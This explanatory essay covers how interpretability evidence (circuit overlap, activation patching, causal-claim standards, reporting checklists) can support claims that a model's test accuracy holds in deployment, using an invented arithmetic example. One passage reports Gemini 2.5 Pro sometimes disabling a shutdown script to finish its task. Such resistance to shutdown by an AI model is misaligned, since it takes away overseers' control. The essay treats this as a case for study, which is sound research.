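Every number in this case is invented. The company is checking its claim that the model's first-month accuracy on sums of two numbers below 1,000 will be within 3 percentage points of its test score. The model gets 96% of 2,000 digit sums right.

Logs suggest that 70% of users' sums will be in digits. Another 22% will be in words with both numbers below 100, and 8% will be in words with at least one larger number. The company rewrites test items in the styles it finds in the logs and marks the model's answers. Accuracy is 95% on the smaller word sums and 91% on the larger ones. Reweighting predicts an overall accuracy of

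$$0.70 \times 0.96 + 0.22 \times 0.95 + 0.08 \times 0.91 \approx 95.4\%.$$

The company then compares circuits on the exact version it plans to release. The circuits for adding numbers written as digits and as words have a Jaccard index of 0.30. But the digit circuit has an index of 0.26 with a circuit for spelling out the same sums, which involves no adding. Most of the overlap between the two addition circuits may come from reading numbers, so the company gives that overlap almost no weight.

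Next, it locates the carry using digit sums, then copies carries from word sums that the model answers correctly into new digit sums. The answer changes as predicted in 88% of swaps from the smaller word sums, 35% of swaps from the larger ones, and 93% of swaps between digit sums. No patch has a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place.

To learn how often this test misleads, the company trains 40 small models to add in words by the same method as in digits, and 40 to memorise the answers to word sums. It then tests them on unseen sums to check that the training worked. At least 80% of swaps succeed in 36 of the models that add and in 4 of those that memorise. The company has to assume that these rates also hold for the full model. If they do, its confidence in a shared mechanism rises from 50% to 90% for the smaller word sums and falls from 50% to 10% for the larger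 ones.

Finally, the company presents the same sums as exam questions and as chat messages. Accuracy differs by 0.4 points, so recognising a test seems to have little effect on the model's arithmetic. For a claim about honesty, the company would also need probes and steering.

For the smaller word sums, the model has a matching mechanism and behaves well, so the company can extend its claim to pairs of numbers it never tested. For the larger ones, it reports 91% accuracy on the phrasings it tried, makes no claim about other phrasings, and marks 100 such sums from users each week. It can still keep its overall claim. If accuracy on the other sums holds, accuracy on the larger word sums would have to drop below about 61% for the overall figure to fall more than 3 points below the test score.

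### Rules that a computation must satisfy

Several papers from 2026 propose making this kind of internal evidence a regular part of evaluation. *Beyond Accuracy* makes the most concrete proposal. The user writes rules that any reliable solution to a task must satisfy, then intervenes on the model to check them on each example. The score is the share of examples that pass.

The demonstration uses two copies of a small model that turn English requests into SQL, the language of database queries. A request might ask for a "url" when the database calls that column "website". One copy was given a description of the database with each training example, so it could learn to look the name up. The other was never given a description and had to rely on memorised patterns. It still got 93.5% of table and column names right on the test set, compared with 99.1% for the first copy.

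The researchers then used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the description, and applied three rules:

- Sensitivity: changing the word must change the model's preference between the two possible names by a minimum amount.
- Recovery: copying the activations at that word from the original prompt, in some single layer, must restore at least 90% of the change.
- Reuse: the layer that most often works across the examples must also work on this one.

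The model trained with descriptions passed all three rules on 76% of examples, compared with 59% for the memorising model. At other thresholds, the model trained with descriptions also did better, by 10 to 20 points.

A gap in this direction is encouraging, but a pass on one example is weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.76/0.59, or about 1.3, which would raise a 50% belief to 56%. The pass rate over 100 examples is more informative, but the experiment included only one trained model of each kind, so it can't show how much the rate varies among models of the same kind.

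The claim that ordinary scores did not reveal the problem is also doubtful. When the researchers counted only fully correct queries, the memorising model scored 72.1% and the other model scored 94.0%. This gap of about 22 points is larger than the 17-point gap in the rule scores.

The rules may also depend less on internals than they seem to. Sensitivity can be checked from the model's output probabilities alone. When sensitivity is present, recovery should usually be present too, because the prompts differ in a single word, and copying that word's activations in an early layer restores almost everything that differs between the runs. Reuse could add information, but the paper's evidence for it compares the share of examples covered by three layers in one model with the share covered by a single layer in the other. The paper also gives two values for the average difference in sensitivity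 between the models, 1.23 and 0.93.

*Beyond Accuracy* limits its proposal to tasks with a well-defined algorithm, and calls for setting the thresholds using tasks whose mechanisms researchers already know. Such tasks could also provide the error rates needed to apply Bayes' rule.

### Standards for methods and claims

Lee and colleagues set three standards for the interpretation itself. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some test or intervention could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism across runs and after small changes to the input. It must also predict what the model will do in new conditions. The company's account of the carry meets this last standard only if the company writes down what a swap will do before making the swap.

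They rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. They judge probing reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive. In their ratings, sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and attention maps fail all three standards. They rate concept bottleneck models, which are trained to make decisions through labelled concepts, as falsifiable but not predictive. The ratings don't cover circuit discovery or activation patching as separate families, so they don't show whether the company's main tools meet the standards.

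Joshi and colleagues focus on how researchers word their claims about a result. They use Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions. On the lowest rung, researchers observe that two things occur together, for example that carry features are active when the model gets a word sum right. On the middle rung, they intervene and measure what changes, for example by copying carries between sums. On the highest rung, they ask what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether the model would have got one user's sum wrong without the carry.

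Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one. Even if copying a carry changes the answer in 88% of swaps, the company can't conclude from this alone that the carry caused any particular user's result.

A company could combine these proposals by using rules to score its model, choosing methods that meet Lee and colleagues' standards, and using the causal ladder to word its conclusions. It would still need to know how often a model with a different mechanism passes. *Beyond Accuracy* gives one such figure, the memorising model's 59%.

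### Judging tools by what they predict

A contrary view is that mechanistic analysis matters only if it improves results on a practical task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models should be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". It recommends choosing a task that tracks a real safety goal and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

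The team reached this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers had made the autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more closely, but couldn't tell how a given level of error affected their usefulness. The team learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on the autoencoders' features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly didn't.

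In another investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that they stopped there because the simple method had worked.

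This view suggests that the company should test the circuit evidence by predicting which results will hold up in deployment, first from scores and transcripts alone and then with the circuit evidence added. If the circuit evidence doesn't improve the predictions, the company should drop it. Simple signals are serious alternatives, as entropy was in de Varda and colleagues' study of arithmetic.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practice task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. Google DeepMind accepts this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that research on internals has to meet two goals, understanding a model and improving a metric,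 and that the metric tends to crowd out understanding because it is easier to see.

The pragmatic view is persuasive for most claims about transfer, because the company can later check whether those predictions were right. Even the rates in Bayes' rule come from scoring a method on cases with known answers. The view helps less when nobody can observe the outcome. Google DeepMind's leading example is the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it describes as revealing misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%, but the rate in real use is unknown, so the company can't check that figure against it. In such cases the company has to rely on causal controls and on tests with models that researchers have trained to have hidden behaviour.

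### What to report

Readers need to see the choices behind a mechanistic check, because those choices can determine the result. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues recommend running each method on baselines where it should find nothing, testing on random or full sets of data, and reporting negative cases. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

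Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to state whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. They also ask them to number the assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For the company's swaps, one assumption is that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant route. A large patch effect can't establish that this assumption holds.

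Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten well-known papers. They report the same for a sample of 30 papers, but the coders for that sample saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found such a section in the main text.

Numerical standards are harder to justify. Under *External Validity* (2026), an online specification for interpretability studies, a study should test at least five intervention strengths and show an effect on the target task more than three times as large as on another task. The effect should also shrink by no more than 30% when the prompt changes. For comparing circuits between model families, the specification recommends reporting a score and fixing the criterion in advance, for example a Jaccard index of at least 0.4. Fixing the criterion first is good advice, but 0.4 would be too lenient within a single model,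 where most of Rai and colleagues' seven non-transferring pairs scored higher.

For a check like the one on sums, the company's report should disclose:

- the behaviour, range of use and tolerance in the claim, and when the company fixed them;
- the model version, system prompt, tools and decoding settings in the test and in deployment;
- where the inputs came from, which ones the company excluded, and whether the mechanistic and behavioural results share inputs;
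- the level of detail at which it compared mechanisms, the method it used to find them, and every threshold;
- the scores for random, unrelated-task and whole-state controls, with their uncertainty;
- every intervention it tried, including strengths and directions that had no effect;
- the causal assumptions, and how often the check gives a false match on cases with known mechanisms;
- how well someone could predict the result from transcripts and output probabilities alone;
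- the code and data, or the reason for withholding them and the name of any outsider who examined them.

The report should also contain a numerical forecast for deployment and a date for checking it. If companies published these forecasts and their outcomes, including the failures, researchers could begin to measure how often a matching mechanism accompanies a test result that holds in deployment.
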